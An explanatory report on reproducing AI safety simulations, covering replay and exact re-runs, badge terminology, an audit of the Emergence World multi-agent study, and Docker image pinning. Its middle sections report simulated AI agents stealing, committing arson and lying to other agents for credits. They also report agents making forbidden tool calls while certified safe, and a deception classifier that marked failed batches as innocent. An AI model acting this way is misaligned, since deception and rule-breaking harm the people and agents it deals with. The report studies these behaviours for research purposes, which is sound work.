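# Making AI Safety Simulations Reproducible: Code, Containers, Archived Data and State Checksums

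## What it means to reproduce an AI simulation

An AI safety simulation is an experiment in which researchers observe AI agents in an artificial world. The agents are usually programs built around a large language model (LLM), a system that writes text in reply to text. The surrounding program turns the model's replies into actions, such as sending a message or spending money, and adds the results to the next prompt. Some safety questions concern slow developments, such as whether agents keep following a rule once breaking it benefits them, or whether one small lapse leads to others. These questions call for a long-horizon simulation, in which the agents act over many steps, often for days, and the effects of their actions persist.

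An AI simulation is hard to check. Readers see a few tables and some quoted behaviour in the paper, drawn from a very large number of model replies, and usually cannot tell whether a second run would have gone the same way. Whether they can find out depends on how much the researchers publish of their code, logs, software and model versions, and random seeds. It also depends on what readers want to establish, and people use "reproducible" to mean several things.

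### An example: two agents and a grain store

Take an invented simulation, small enough to follow by hand. Agents A and B share a store that holds 20 sacks of grain, and a rule allows each of them at most two sacks a day. Every morning the program draws a random number to decide which agent acts first. Each agent's model then receives a prompt with the current number of sacks and the agent's own notes from earlier days, and replies with a number of sacks to take and a new note. In the evening the program draws a second random number, from 0 to 3, and adds that many sacks as the harvest. The run lasts 30 days, and the researchers want to know how often the agents break the rule. A log records every prompt, reply, draw and change. In summary, its first two days look like this:

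| Day | Acts first | A takes | B takes | Harvest | Store at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

Agent B broke the rule on day 2. Agent A mentioned this in its new note and has written B a message that the program will deliver on day 3.

The state of a run is everything that determines how it continues. Here that means the 15 sacks, both agents' notes, the undelivered message, and the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, which is easy to forget. The program takes these numbers from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that computes a random-looking sequence (the random stream) from a starting number (the seed). The same generator with the same seed always produces the same stream. The program draws two numbers a day, so it has used four by the second night. If someone restores the sacks, the notes and the message but restarts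 the generator from its seed, day 3 gets the first two numbers again instead of the fifth and sixth. A then acts first and the harvest is three sacks, as on day 1.

A hash, also called a checksum or digest, is a short fixed-length value computed from bytes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a 15 to a 14 in a saved state gives a different result. A file checksum shows that a downloaded log is an unaltered copy, while a state checksum, computed at a given step of a simulation, lets people compare two runs at that step.

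### Four levels of checking

The least demanding check is recomputation, which means deriving the published numbers again from the archived logs without running the simulation. The checker needs the logs and the script that turns them into results. A match shows that the numbers follow from the logs, but not that the published program produced those logs or that another run would look similar.

Calculating a result from a log involves choices. Suppose agent B broke the rule on 6 of the 30 days, and on 5 other days the model's reply was unreadable and the program recorded no withdrawal. The breach rate is 20% if the reporting rule counts all days and 24% if it counts only days with a readable reply. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) re-graded preserved outputs from several benchmarks and found that changing only the reporting rule moved scores by up to 20.9 percentage points.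 They also audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents, and found none that reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. Archived logs also let outsiders ask new questions. In the public records of GAP, a tool-safety project, Masters and colleagues found that 20.6% of the agent responses certified as safe had made forbidden tool calls.

Replay goes a step further. The checker runs the world's code again and feeds in the recorded model responses instead of calling the model. This requires the code, the starting state, the seeds, the recorded responses and the right supporting software. Authors often supply that software as a container image, which is a packaged filesystem containing a program and the software it needs. The program runs on the host's operating-system kernel. In the grain study, the program would read "take 3" from the log at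 the point where it originally queried the model, and it would have to arrive at 15 sacks on the second night. A successful replay shows that the published code turns the recorded responses into the published course of events. It does not test whether the model originally gave those responses or would give them again.

Some long simulations already offer this. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for language models as long-term personal assistants, supports rebuilding its tables and, separately, replaying recorded actions in the archived simulator. Its verification records list passing checks for all 144 main trajectories. *FM-Bench* (2026) is a management simulation in which agents compete in runs of 20 simulated years. Its developers say anyone can replay every reported result bit for bit from its log. Several runs stopped when a model provider failed, and the developers resumed them from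 the same log.

Recording the seed alone does not guarantee an accurate replay. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 unsuccessful agent runs from AppWorld, a test environment of simulated applications such as a phone and an e-mail service, and executed the recorded code again without calling a model. With the declared seed, 42 of the 71 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test verdict. When they also reset the random number generator to that seed before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the difference came from login tokens, whose expiry times the program draws at random. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed text and compared only databases and verdicts, 66 runs matched without the resets and 70 with them. A claim that a replay succeeded is therefore hard to interpret unless it states what was compared.

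In an exact re-run, the checker runs the world and the model again and obtains the same states, bit for bit. This requires everything needed for replay, plus the model itself, its settings, and the position in the random stream from which the model's words are drawn. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) argue in *The Token Not Taken* that exact re-runs are possible in principle. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and a sampler draws one of them. If equal text gives equal probabilities, two copies of a model with the same parameters, preceding text and position in the random stream will draw the same token. Their texts and stream positions will then still match, so the same argument applies to each later token.

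Rerunning a simulation with the same model, prompt and seeds may not reproduce it, because small numerical differences in the computation can shift the model's output probabilities. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), one of 192 episodes broke off with a transmission error. The researchers ran it again with the same model, prompt and seeds, and the new run differed from the part of the old one that had already been completed. They kept the new run as a separate, complete trajectory instead of splicing its ending onto the old beginning, which was surely right. Exact reproduction is even harder with a hosted model, which is reachable only through its provider's service. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, does not guarantee byte-exact replay of remote model calls because, according to its documentation, re-running a prompt next month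 "is a new experiment". The model may also be unavailable by then, a caveat included in the release of *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for multi-agent runs that last weeks.

A successful exact re-run shows that the published materials fully determine the run, but it is weak evidence for the finding. If the grain program miscounts sacks, the re-run will repeat the same miscount. It will also reproduce a result that depends on one lucky seed.

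Independent replication addresses that weakness by having other people test whether the finding recurs in new runs, without requiring identical states. They need a usable description of the method, a suitable model, and a statement of what would count as the same finding. They may use the original code or write their own. For the grain store, they might run 50 simulations with new seeds and check whether agent B still breaks the rule about one day in five. Success shows that the finding does not depend on chance events in one run and, if the code is new, that it does not depend on bugs in the original program. It does not show that the original numbers were computed correctly. Failure is harder to interpret, since a different model version, an unreported setting or chance could each explain it. A finding may recur even if nobody can replay the original logs, or fail to recur after an exact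 re-run has succeeded.

### The ACM's terms and badges

Other vocabularies draw different distinctions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computer scientists' society and publisher, defines three terms in *Artifact Review and Badging*. All three concern artifacts, the digital objects that a study uses or generates, such as code, input data and logs. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group can obtain the same result using the authors' artifacts. Replicability means that an independent group can obtain the same result using artifacts it developed completely independently.

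In 2020, after discussions with a standards body, the ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). It left documents that already carried badges unchanged, so a 2019 paper marked "Results Replicated" passed the test now called "Results Reproduced". The confusion is older than the badges. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces one usage to Jon Claerbout's geophysics group at Stanford in the early 1990s, which called work reproducible if a colleague could rebuild its figures from the authors' code and data. A 2009 workshop paper on machine learning reversed the terms and others followed it, while political scientists commonly use "replication" for both.

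The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) draws the line by data. Reproducibility there means consistent results from the same data, code and conditions; replicability means consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data. The ACM's line depends on who made the artifacts. For simulations the two lines part when outsiders run the authors' code afresh with new seeds:

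| What the checker does | ACM since 2020 | National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | reproducibility | reproducibility |
| Replay | reproducibility | reproducibility |
| Exact re-run | reproducibility | reproducibility |
| Independent replication, authors' code | reproducibility | replicability |
| Independent replication, new code | replicability | replicability |

The ACM also recommends badges for published papers. "Artifacts Available" means that the artifacts are in an archival repository. "Artifacts Evaluated", which has a Functional level and a higher Reusable level, means that reviewers found the artifacts documented, consistent, complete and exercisable. "Results Validated" means that other people have obtained the main results. Under the superseded first version of the policy, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), an available artifact does not have to be complete,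 and a functional one may omit proprietary components if the authors document how to obtain them. A simulation could therefore earn the Functional badge under that version without including its language model. Even the strongest badge, Results Validated, does not certify an exact re-run, because the results have to agree only within an acceptable tolerance.

### How reproduction fared in software engineering

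*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined studies that used large language models (LLMs) and appeared at two 2024 conferences, the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) and Automated Software Engineering (ASE). The sample included the 78 of 425 ICSE articles that experimented with LLMs, plus seven ASE articles, all with ACM badges, added in the hope of better artifacts. Of these 85 articles, 69 used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of those 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and five of the 18 were complete enough to run.

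The team put each of the five studies in a container, made repairs that left the experiment unchanged, and ran it up to 30 times, stopping early if the bill reached $500. They judged an original figure reproducible if it fell within the 95% interval estimated from their own repetitions. Two of the five studies reproduced partly, and the other three did not reproduce. One of those three tested how well models translate programs between programming languages. It reported a success rate of 85.5% for programs written in Go, but the team's 15 repetitions gave an interval of 50.1% to 54.5%. The original paper named GPT-4 without a version, so the team had to pick one, and the gap could just as easily come from a different model as from a fault in the original figure.

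Most articles failed long before that stage. Thirty-five of the 85 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to recover. Eight did not identify the model beyond phrases such as "ChatGPT". Of the 18 promising articles, six lacked necessary files, and the team could not run the code for any of them. Six had problems with software library versions, though the team got two of these working. Five contained general code errors, and five relied on models that OpenAI had withdrawn. Only the withdrawal of models is specific to commercial language models; the other problems come from ordinary carelessness with research software.

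Badges were a poor guide to whether artifacts remained available and reusable. A year after the award, half of the articles with a "Reusable" badge did not meet the ACM's requirements for it. Williams, Aleti and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research*, checked the links in 177 LLM papers from ICSE 2023 to 2025 and found that nine had expired, including two in papers with an "Artifacts Available" badge.

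Angermeir and colleagues did not study safety simulations, and their sample covers one model provider and two conferences. They attempted what this report calls independent replication, using the original papers' code, so their result does not separate the effects of incomplete releases from those of changed models. Their success rate may not apply to simulations, but the causes of failure probably do, because a simulation also consists of files, libraries and a model that someone can withdraw.

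### Why length makes matters worse

When a model translates 200 separate programs, an odd answer to the third doesn't affect the fourth, but in the grain store simulation one different action can change later prompts. Suppose that in a second run agent B takes two sacks on day 2 instead of three. The store ends the day at 16, A writes no note about a breach, and no message goes out, so on day 3 both models receive prompts that differ from the original ones. A big harvest may bring the number of sacks back to its level in the original run, but the note will still be missing for the remaining 28 days.

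Hydari and Iqbal write this loop as S<sub>r</sub> → Y<sub>r</sub> → A<sub>r</sub> → O<sub>r</sub> → S<sub>r+1</sub>. In round r, the state S leads to a model output Y, the program reads an action A from it, the world returns an observation O, and all of these go into the next state. Any change in Y can therefore reach every later output. Runs with more model calls are also less likely to match the original throughout. If, for illustration, each call had a 99.9% chance of matching, independently of the others, the whole run would have a 94% chance of matching over the grain store's 60 calls and less than a 1% chance over 5,000.

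Real agents seem to diverge much sooner. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that repeated runs of the same task typically diverged within the first tokens the model wrote. Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model takes its most probable token instead of sampling, delayed the divergence but did not prevent it. Longer runs also matched less often in the AppWorld replays, which involved no model. With the declared seed, 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions matched, compared with 38 of the 47 shorter ones. Liu and Lu caution that long runs also tended to contain repeated logins, so length may not be the cause.

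Once a difference between runs appears, it may grow or shrink as the simulation continues. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) describes committees of five agents that deliberated for 20 rounds. Under deterministic execution, exact re-runs were identical. Rewording the opening scenario without changing its meaning made the committees' preferences drift apart over the rounds and sometimes changed the final decision. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction between agents amplified some small changes and dampened others, depending on the model and the change. Two 30-day runs of the grain store could therefore differ in almost every note and still both show agent B breaking the rule about one day in five.

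## Listing everything a run depends on

One changed input can alter the rest of a long run, so researchers need to list the inputs before they start. Some inputs can't be recovered later unless the program logs them during the run, such as which search results an agent saw or which of two replies reached the program first.

Researchers can make the list by following one turn of the simulation through the code, such as a day in the grain store, and noting every value the program uses and where it comes from. They can do the same for the code that starts the run, restarts it after a crash, and turns its log into results.

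Researchers then freeze, record or describe each item. They can freeze an item, such as a prompt file, if they can store it and give it to someone else. If they cannot fix an item in advance, the program can often record it at each use, as with a model's replies. They can only describe the rest, such as the servers behind a hosted model.

| Item | What to list | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Repository and commit (the identifier of one exact version) | Freeze |
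| Configuration | Every setting, including defaults, timeouts and retry limits | Freeze |
| Prompts | Templates and role descriptions | Freeze the templates, record each completed prompt |
| Tools | Code, descriptions and conditions of use | Freeze local tools, record what remote ones return |
| Model and sampling | Exact version, temperature, length limits | Freeze a downloadable model; for a hosted one, record replies and describe the rest |
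| Initial world | Map, balances, memories, database contents | Freeze |
| Scheduler | Turn order and the rule for simultaneous actions | Freeze the rule, record the actual order |
| Clocks | Start time, speed, time zone | Freeze a simulated clock, record a real one |
| Random streams | Seeds, and which part of the program uses which stream | Freeze the seeds, record the positions |
| Live external data | Source, query, response and time | Record |
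| Human interventions | Restarts, edits, messages to agents | Record the action, describe the reason |
| Scorer | Counting rules, judge model and its prompt | Freeze the rules, record every verdict |

### The five worlds of Emergence World

*Emergence World* is a demanding test for such a list. Emergence AI, a company that sells agent software to businesses, ran five worlds of ten agents each for 15 days. Four worlds each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Roles, rules and starting resources were the same in all five worlds.

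The agents moved between more than 40 locations and had over 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places. They needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. They could propose and vote on laws. They could also punch each other, steal credits and burn buildings, though the rules prohibited all three. Live New York weather, news feeds and internet access connected the worlds to real events.

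All ten agents survived in both the Claude and Gemini worlds. The Claude world recorded no punches, thefts or arson, while crimes accumulated throughout the Gemini run. Every agent died in the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds, and three survived in the mixed world. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in only 0.4% when they lived in a mixed population. The researchers conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the population around it.

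That conclusion assumes that the worlds differed only in their residents' models. Checking this first requires knowing exactly which models ran and with what settings. The published identifiers, such as gpt-5-mini, don't include a dated version, and the researchers report "vendor-default" temperatures without giving the numbers. They label the model in the Grok world as non-reasoning, while their table for the mixed world lists only grok-4-1-fast. The shorter name is probably an abbreviation, but if the variants differed, the drop from 4.6% to 0.4% would have a second possible cause.

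Each world also had four LLM-driven system agents that the residents could not see. One administered proposals and carried out those that passed, another wrote a daily newspaper, a third accepted or rejected blog posts, and a fourth reviewed code for new tools. An accepted blog post raised its writer's influence, so a stricter blog reviewer could have changed what the residents did next. The appendix on these system agents does not name their models.

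### Turn order, clocks and live data

Turn order matters whenever two agents want the same thing. A thief in Emergence World takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten, so if two agents rob the same victim, the first may leave nothing for the second. In an excerpt from the Grok world's log, agent Blackbox punches agent Anchor and Anchor punches back, both at 18:25. The excerpt is in chronological order, but the times alone would not show who struck first. Giving every action a sequence number would record the order.

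A program that rotates through the agents in a fixed order gives the same turn order every time. If it instead handles replies as they arrive, the order depends on how quickly the model provider responds, and researchers can only record it. The scheduler also determines how often each agent acts. Kade, a Claude-based agent, took 1,826 actions in the Claude world and 4,122 in the mixed world. Perhaps survivors got more turns as other agents died, or response times differed. Either way, the raw crime counts from the two worlds reflect unequal opportunities to commit crimes.

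The clock raises a similar problem. The researchers describe the 15 days as real time in one place and as simulated time in another, and their table of daily classifier results covers 17 dates. If energy drained in real time, an agent with a slow model would get fewer turns before it starved. A simulated clock avoids this because it moves only when the program advances it. *Simulation World*, a guide to the Python agent framework mango, includes an example program that starts at time zero and steps through scheduled events until it reaches 20 simulated seconds.

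Random streams are easier to control if the code shows which components use them. Empirical's *Create a world*, a guide to a C++ library for simulating organisms, recommends creating one seeded generator and passing it explicitly to the world and its organisms. The list of shared settings for the five worlds doesn't include a seed, so readers can't tell whether anything outside the models was random.

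Live data needs more thought because some of it depends on what the agents do. New York's weather is the same whatever they decide, so a recorded weather series can be reused in any new run. Search results depend on the query. Recorded results are enough for a replay, but an agent in a new run may search for something that isn't in the recording. Researchers then have to allow a live search, return an error, or restrict all agents to a fixed collection of documents.

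Emergence AI's researchers say that switching off the live signals makes experiments repeatable under identical conditions, apart from variation in the models. Repeatability would also require a fixed turn order and fixed seeds. Switching off the signals would remove the exposure to outside events that the platform was partly built to study, so recording the signals is better where possible.

### What the release contains

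The paper promises prompts, environment configuration and logs, including the raw vote, proposal and tool-call records behind its tables and figures. In a copy of the *Emergence World* repository's front page from 13 June 2026, the tool-call data were still marked "Coming Soon", and the folder list included no simulation code. A day earlier, *Emergence-World by EmergenceAI*, a summary on the software-tracking site SourcePulse, also noted that key data were still to come and that setup instructions were lacking. The data may have been released since. The table draws on the paper and on the repository as it stood in June.

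| Item | Available | Not available |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Descriptions of the architecture and simulation loop | Simulation code, commit, internal agent framework |
| Configuration | Starting credits, retry limit, voting threshold | A configuration file that the program can load |
| Prompts | Template, ten role descriptions, constitution | Completed prompts, system agents' prompts |
| Tools | Catalogue of names and functions | Tool code |
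| Models | Identifiers, assignment of models to agents | Dated versions, numerical temperatures, system agents' models |
| Initial world | Landmarks, agent profiles | Database snapshot |
| Scheduler, clock, randomness | Document on turns and scheduling, time zone | Recorded turn order, seeds |
| Live data | Types of source | Recorded responses |
| Human interventions | The slogan "No resets" | A log of interventions, or a statement that there were none |
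| Logs | Short excerpts, links for viewing each world in a browser | Full action logs |
| Scorer | Metric definitions, classifier prompt | Verdict for each action |

Readers could not recompute the paper's results from the June release, beyond adding up numbers already printed in the paper. The full logs would let them do so and help them resolve discrepancies. For example, one table lists 28 arsons by an agent called Flora in the mixed world, while an appendix gives her total as 56. The higher figure may include failed attempts, but readers would need the logs to check.

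Replay would also require the missing code, starting database, model replies and external data. The browser links labelled "Replay" only show recordings. An exact re-run would be even harder, since it would need the hosted models as they were in spring 2026. The researchers promise to document the closest successor to any model a vendor retires.

Another team could loosely replicate the simulation by building its own world from the released prompts, roles, tool catalogue and constitution, but it would have to guess at some of the rules. For instance, the paper describes votes among the agents present at the town hall, whereas the constitution requires 70% of all agents. With three of ten agents present, a proposal could pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

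The researchers ran each configuration several times and got broadly the same outcome, but the published numbers come from one representative run per condition. They make no statistical claims about which model is better, and they chose cheaper model variants rather than each vendor's best.

### Why the scorer belongs on the list

Punches and thefts are easy to count because each has its own tool, but lies are harder. To find them, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, review all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50. They then checked each action it flagged as deceptive against the record of credit transfers and other logged facts. In a typical confirmed case, an agent begged for credits, claiming to have none, while the ledger showed that it had some.

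| World | Flagged as deception | Confirmed | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audit confirmed 39 of the 81 flags. In some of the false alarms, the classifier had treated truthful complaints about thefts or arson as fabrications. Before the audit, the Claude and mixed worlds looked almost equally deceptive, with 29 flags against 28. Afterwards the count was 18 against 12, or 29 against 12 with the 11 declared experiments in which Claude agents spread false claims to test how others would react. The counts also depend on the unit, since a lie told to five agents produced five flags, and the 29 flags in the Claude world came from only about six episodes.

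The audit could not find lies that the classifier had missed. The classifier received at most 300 characters of each action's details, and when a request to it failed, the program marked all 50 actions in the batch as innocent. This happened to four batches from the Claude world, four from the Grok world and one from the Gemini world. Anyone who repeats the scoring therefore needs the batch size, the character limit and the rule for handling failed requests, as well as the model and prompt.

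People can be part of the scorer too. The researchers used a written rubric to give each world an overall label by hand. They labelled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction without governance", which the rubric reserves for intact populations, although all ten agents had died. By the rubric's wording, "collapse" fits better. Definitions can also change between documents. The repository listed nine indicators in June and the paper listed eleven, and "M3" meant space exploration in one and voting in the other.

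### Scoring how complete a trace is

A checklist makes missing items easier to notice. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) turned one into a program that scores the trace of an agent run on twelve fields: the evaluation's purpose, the task sample, the model version, the prompts and agent setup, tools and permissions, raw messages and tool calls, the scorer's identity, errors and retries, a transcript with a reference for replay, notes on policy and counterfactual replay, checks for leaked answers and gamed scores, and a statement of remaining uncertainty. Each field scores 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and the average is the sufficiency score.

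The four traces scored between 0.458 and 0.833, but the highest score went to a synthetic example that Solozobov built by hand. The two public agent traces, one from a coding session and one from web research, both scored 0.458. A real log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, scored 0.667, though a mock model produced the replies. Even 0.458 is too high, because the person or program doing the scoring supplies the content of two of the twelve fields. Without those two fields, each public trace scores 0.35.

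None of the four traces met the preconditions for counterfactual replay (rerunning a decision after changing something, such as the agent's permissions). Solozobov inferred this from three of the fields and did not attempt any replays. One of those fields, the notes on policy and counterfactual replay, can never score above "partial", so no trace could have passed in full. A more informative result is that none of the three real traces identified the exact model version. Replay from recorded responses is less demanding, but the study did not test whether the traces would support it.

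Solozobov's program is public and deterministic, so others can recompute the scores. Doing so can confirm the arithmetic, but not the choice of fields or their equal weights, which are one person's judgement. Solozobov calls this the main weakness and plans to have two annotators label the required evidence. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a related benchmark, takes its vocabulary from Solozobov's earlier work, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation.

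The list of missing fields is more useful than the score. Both public traces scored 0.458, but the coding trace had no scorer identified, while the web-research trace had gaps in its raw messages and tool calls. The checklist also needs more fields for long-horizon simulations, because none of its twelve covers turn order, clocks or random seeds.

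## Packaging the software in a container

A simulation's own code is only part of the software that determines a run. The grain store program also needs a Python interpreter and some libraries and operating-system tools, and a change in any of them can alter the result. There is no guarantee that the recommended random generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, will give the same stream in every version. After an upgrade, the same seed could make agent B act first on day 1 instead of agent A.

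A container image stores a fixed copy of the program and this surrounding software. Docker, the best-known container tool, builds the image from a Dockerfile, a text file whose build steps specify the base image to start from, the packages to install and the files to copy.

### Layers, tags and digests

An image is a stack of read-only layers, each holding the file changes from one build step. In the grain store's image, the lowest layers come from a ready-made base image and contain Debian Linux and Python. A layer above them adds the libraries, and the top layer adds the simulation code.

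Docker computes a hash of each layer of an image and of a configuration file with settings such as the start command. It lists these hashes in a short file called the image manifest. The hash of the manifest is the image's digest. Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI image specification* describes the calculation. Changing one byte in a layer changes the layer's hash, which changes the manifest and therefore the digest. Anyone who downloads an image by digest gets either the original or an error, because Docker recomputes the hashes after the download.

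A tag, such as `python:3.12-slim`, is a name that a publisher attaches to an image and can later move to another one. Docker's *Building best practices* gives the example of `alpine:3.21`, a tag for a small Linux system, which might point to version 3.21.1 at first and to 3.21.4 three months later. Publishers move tags so that people who rebuild their images get security fixes. A paper that names only a tag therefore doesn't identify the software, even if the tag looks like a precise version number.

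A digest identifies an image but does not keep it available. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, searched for 3,620 images that projects had uploaded in 2023 to registries, the online services that store images. They had the digests from the build logs, but 2,079 of the images were no longer available. Researchers should export their image to a file and deposit it with the rest of the release. They should also state the processor architecture, because one digest can refer to several images, each for a different type of processor.

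### Keeping the image and keeping its Dockerfile

A saved image lets readers run exactly the software the authors used, even after the package servers have changed. But it is a large binary file, and readers can't easily tell how the authors made it or replace parts of it. A Dockerfile is short, readable and easy to modify, but most of its steps download something from the internet, and those downloads change over time.

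People often treat a Dockerfile and the image built from it as interchangeable. When Malka and colleagues reviewed 60 publications, they found a psychology tutorial claiming that sharing either one guarantees the same environment, while other authors warned that a Dockerfile is unlikely to recreate an old image precisely. They then reran 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023, using a fresh virtual machine and the original settings for each. Less than two years had passed, but only 3,836 builds (72%) still worked. The base image had disappeared in only 43 of the failures.

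For 1,116 images they had both the old and the new version, and in 1,096 of these pairs they could list the installed packages. The table gives the number of pairs that passed each test:

| Old and new image have | Pairs | Share of 1,096 |
|---|---|---|
| The same packages, in any version | 573 | 52% |
| The same major versions (3.x) | 406 | 37% |
| The same minor versions (3.12.x) | 271 | 25% |
| Exactly the same versions | 70 | 6% |
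| Identical contents in every file | 4 | under 1% |
| The same image hash | 0 | 0% |

Malka and colleagues call two images functionally equivalent if they contain the same components at the same versions. On a strict reading, 6% of pairs met this definition. In half of the pairs, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. The image hashes could not have matched, because none of the original builds had used a fixed timestamp.

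Malka and colleagues also checked whether the practices recommended in the literature were associated with better results, but the effects were weak. Together, the tested practices accounted for about 5% of the variation in whether an image still built and 12% of the variation in how many packages changed version. Some rules for pinning dependencies, which means naming an exact version instead of accepting the newest, were even associated with slightly worse results. The researchers suspect that changes in base images and package managers obscured the effects, and they still advise people who stay with Docker to pin dependencies. Docker's official images, which have a reputation for well-written Dockerfiles, did better than the rest, with 106 of 121 (88%) still building.

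Mismatches also have causes other than age. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories that had at least five stars and had changed a Dockerfile in 2024, and found a Dockerfile that built in 1,123 of them. Solarin built each one twice from scratch with the same tools and compared the digests. Only 30 gave identical images as written, and another 209 did after Solarin fixed the timestamps. The remaining 884, or 79%, differed. Among the pairs Solarin inspected, system logs differed in 43%, caches and small databases in 37%, and compiled files in 20%.

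Both builds ran on the same host, so the study provides little evidence about other machines, processors or later dates, and some of the 239 Dockerfiles that passed might fail on a second computer. Every build in the sample of Malka and colleagues had worked once, whereas some of Solarin's may never have, so the lower build rate (56% against 72%) does not show that newer Dockerfiles are worse.

Many of the differences would not matter to a simulation. Solarin rebuilt the official image for the Go programming language from its published Dockerfile, and three of the five layers matched the copy on Docker's registry, including the 60 MB layer with Go itself. The other two differed in size by nine bytes and two bytes because of timestamps and other metadata. Such differences change the digest but would not affect any harvest or agent's note. A replay mainly needs the right software versions.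 An identical digest is useful because it lets readers confirm that the published image contains what the Dockerfile put there, without trusting the authors.

It is safest to publish both the saved image and the Dockerfile. A replicator should run the saved image first. The Dockerfile documents the image and lets people build a modified version when they want to change a library or fix a bug.

### From an unpinned Dockerfile to a pinned one

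A first Dockerfile for the grain store might look like this:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.12-slim
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y sqlite3
RUN pip install numpy httpx
COPY . /app
CMD ["python", "/app/run.py"]
```

Only the last line is safe. The tag in the first line can move. The second line installs whichever version of the SQLite database tool Debian currently offers, and the third does the same for two Python libraries. The fourth copies everything in the author's folder, which may include old results or a file with an API key (the password for a model provider's service). A pinned version is longer:

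```dockerfile
FROM python:3.12-slim@sha256:<digest>
ARG SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH
ENV PYTHONDONTWRITEBYTECODE=1
COPY repro-sources-list.sh /tmp/
RUN bash /tmp/repro-sources-list.sh && \
    apt-get update && \
    apt-get install --no-install-recommends -y sqlite3 && \
    rm -rf /var/lib/apt/lists/* /var/log/* /var/cache/ldconfig/aux-cache
COPY requirements.lock /app/
RUN pip install --no-cache-dir --no-compile --require-hashes -r /app/requirements.lock
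COPY src/ /app/
CMD ["python", "/app/run.py"]
```

The author builds it with this command:

```
docker buildx build --no-cache --provenance=false \
  --build-arg SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=1790000000 \
  --output type=docker,dest=grain.tar,rewrite-timestamp=true .
```

The first line now names the base image by digest. Docker cautions that this also opts out of automatic security fixes. Using a digest is still the right choice for an archived experiment, but people should run an old image in isolation, not as a public service.

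SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH is a time in seconds since the start of 1970, which build tools can use in place of the current time. The value here falls on 21 September 2026. Authors usually take the value from the last commit, and they should record it because a copy downloaded from an archive may lack the commit history. According to the documentation of BuildKit, the component of Docker that builds images, the variable sets the creation dates in the image's metadata. The files inside the image keep their dates unless the author also turns on `rewrite-timestamp`. That option is off by default because rewriting the layers takes extra work, according to the Reproducible Builds project.

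The project also notes that `apt-get`, Debian's package installer, ignores the variable and installs current packages. The script `repro-sources-list.sh` fixes this by pointing `apt-get` to an archive of Debian's packages as they stood on the chosen date. Pinning a package version on Debian's ordinary servers is riskier, because the build fails once they remove that version.

For Python, the lock file lists every library with its exact version and hash, including libraries that other libraries need. Solarin's own repaired example, however, pins the web library Flask but not the packages Flask depends on, so two builds made a year apart may not match.

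The remaining changes keep caches, logs and compiled Python files out of the image. Dangerzone's *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026) shows why. Dangerzone is a program that processes untrusted documents inside a container. Its developers installed a compiler in a Debian image twice, about a minute apart. Both builds used the same SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH and rewritten timestamps, but their digests differed because four logs and a cache were different. One log recorded that installation started at 09:58:37 in the first build and at 09:59:38 in the second, because SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH does not change the clock inside the container.

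After removing those files and switching to the dated Debian archive, the developers got the same digest every time, and they set up a nightly job to check it. The digest changed in February 2025 because a new version of BuildKit added one field to the image's configuration, which BuildKit's maintainers later corrected. Podman, another container tool, gave a different digest for the same Dockerfile, mostly because it stored the files in a different order. Authors who want others to reproduce a digest therefore have to state which builder and version they used. They can only tell whether a Dockerfile like the one above is reproducible by building it twice, preferably on two machines and some weeks apart. Even a reproducible Dockerfile can be built only while the Debian archive and the Python package server stay online.

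### Nix, Guix and Apptainer

Nix and Guix are package managers designed to avoid most of this drift. The user pins one revision of the entire package collection, and the tool builds each package in an isolated environment, using inputs that the collection identifies by hash. Two people who pin the same revision get the same version of every package, including basic system libraries. Malka and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, in which Nix rebuilt software bit for bit on a large scale. Both tools can also produce ordinary container images, so readers who only want to run the simulation don't have to learn Nix or Guix.

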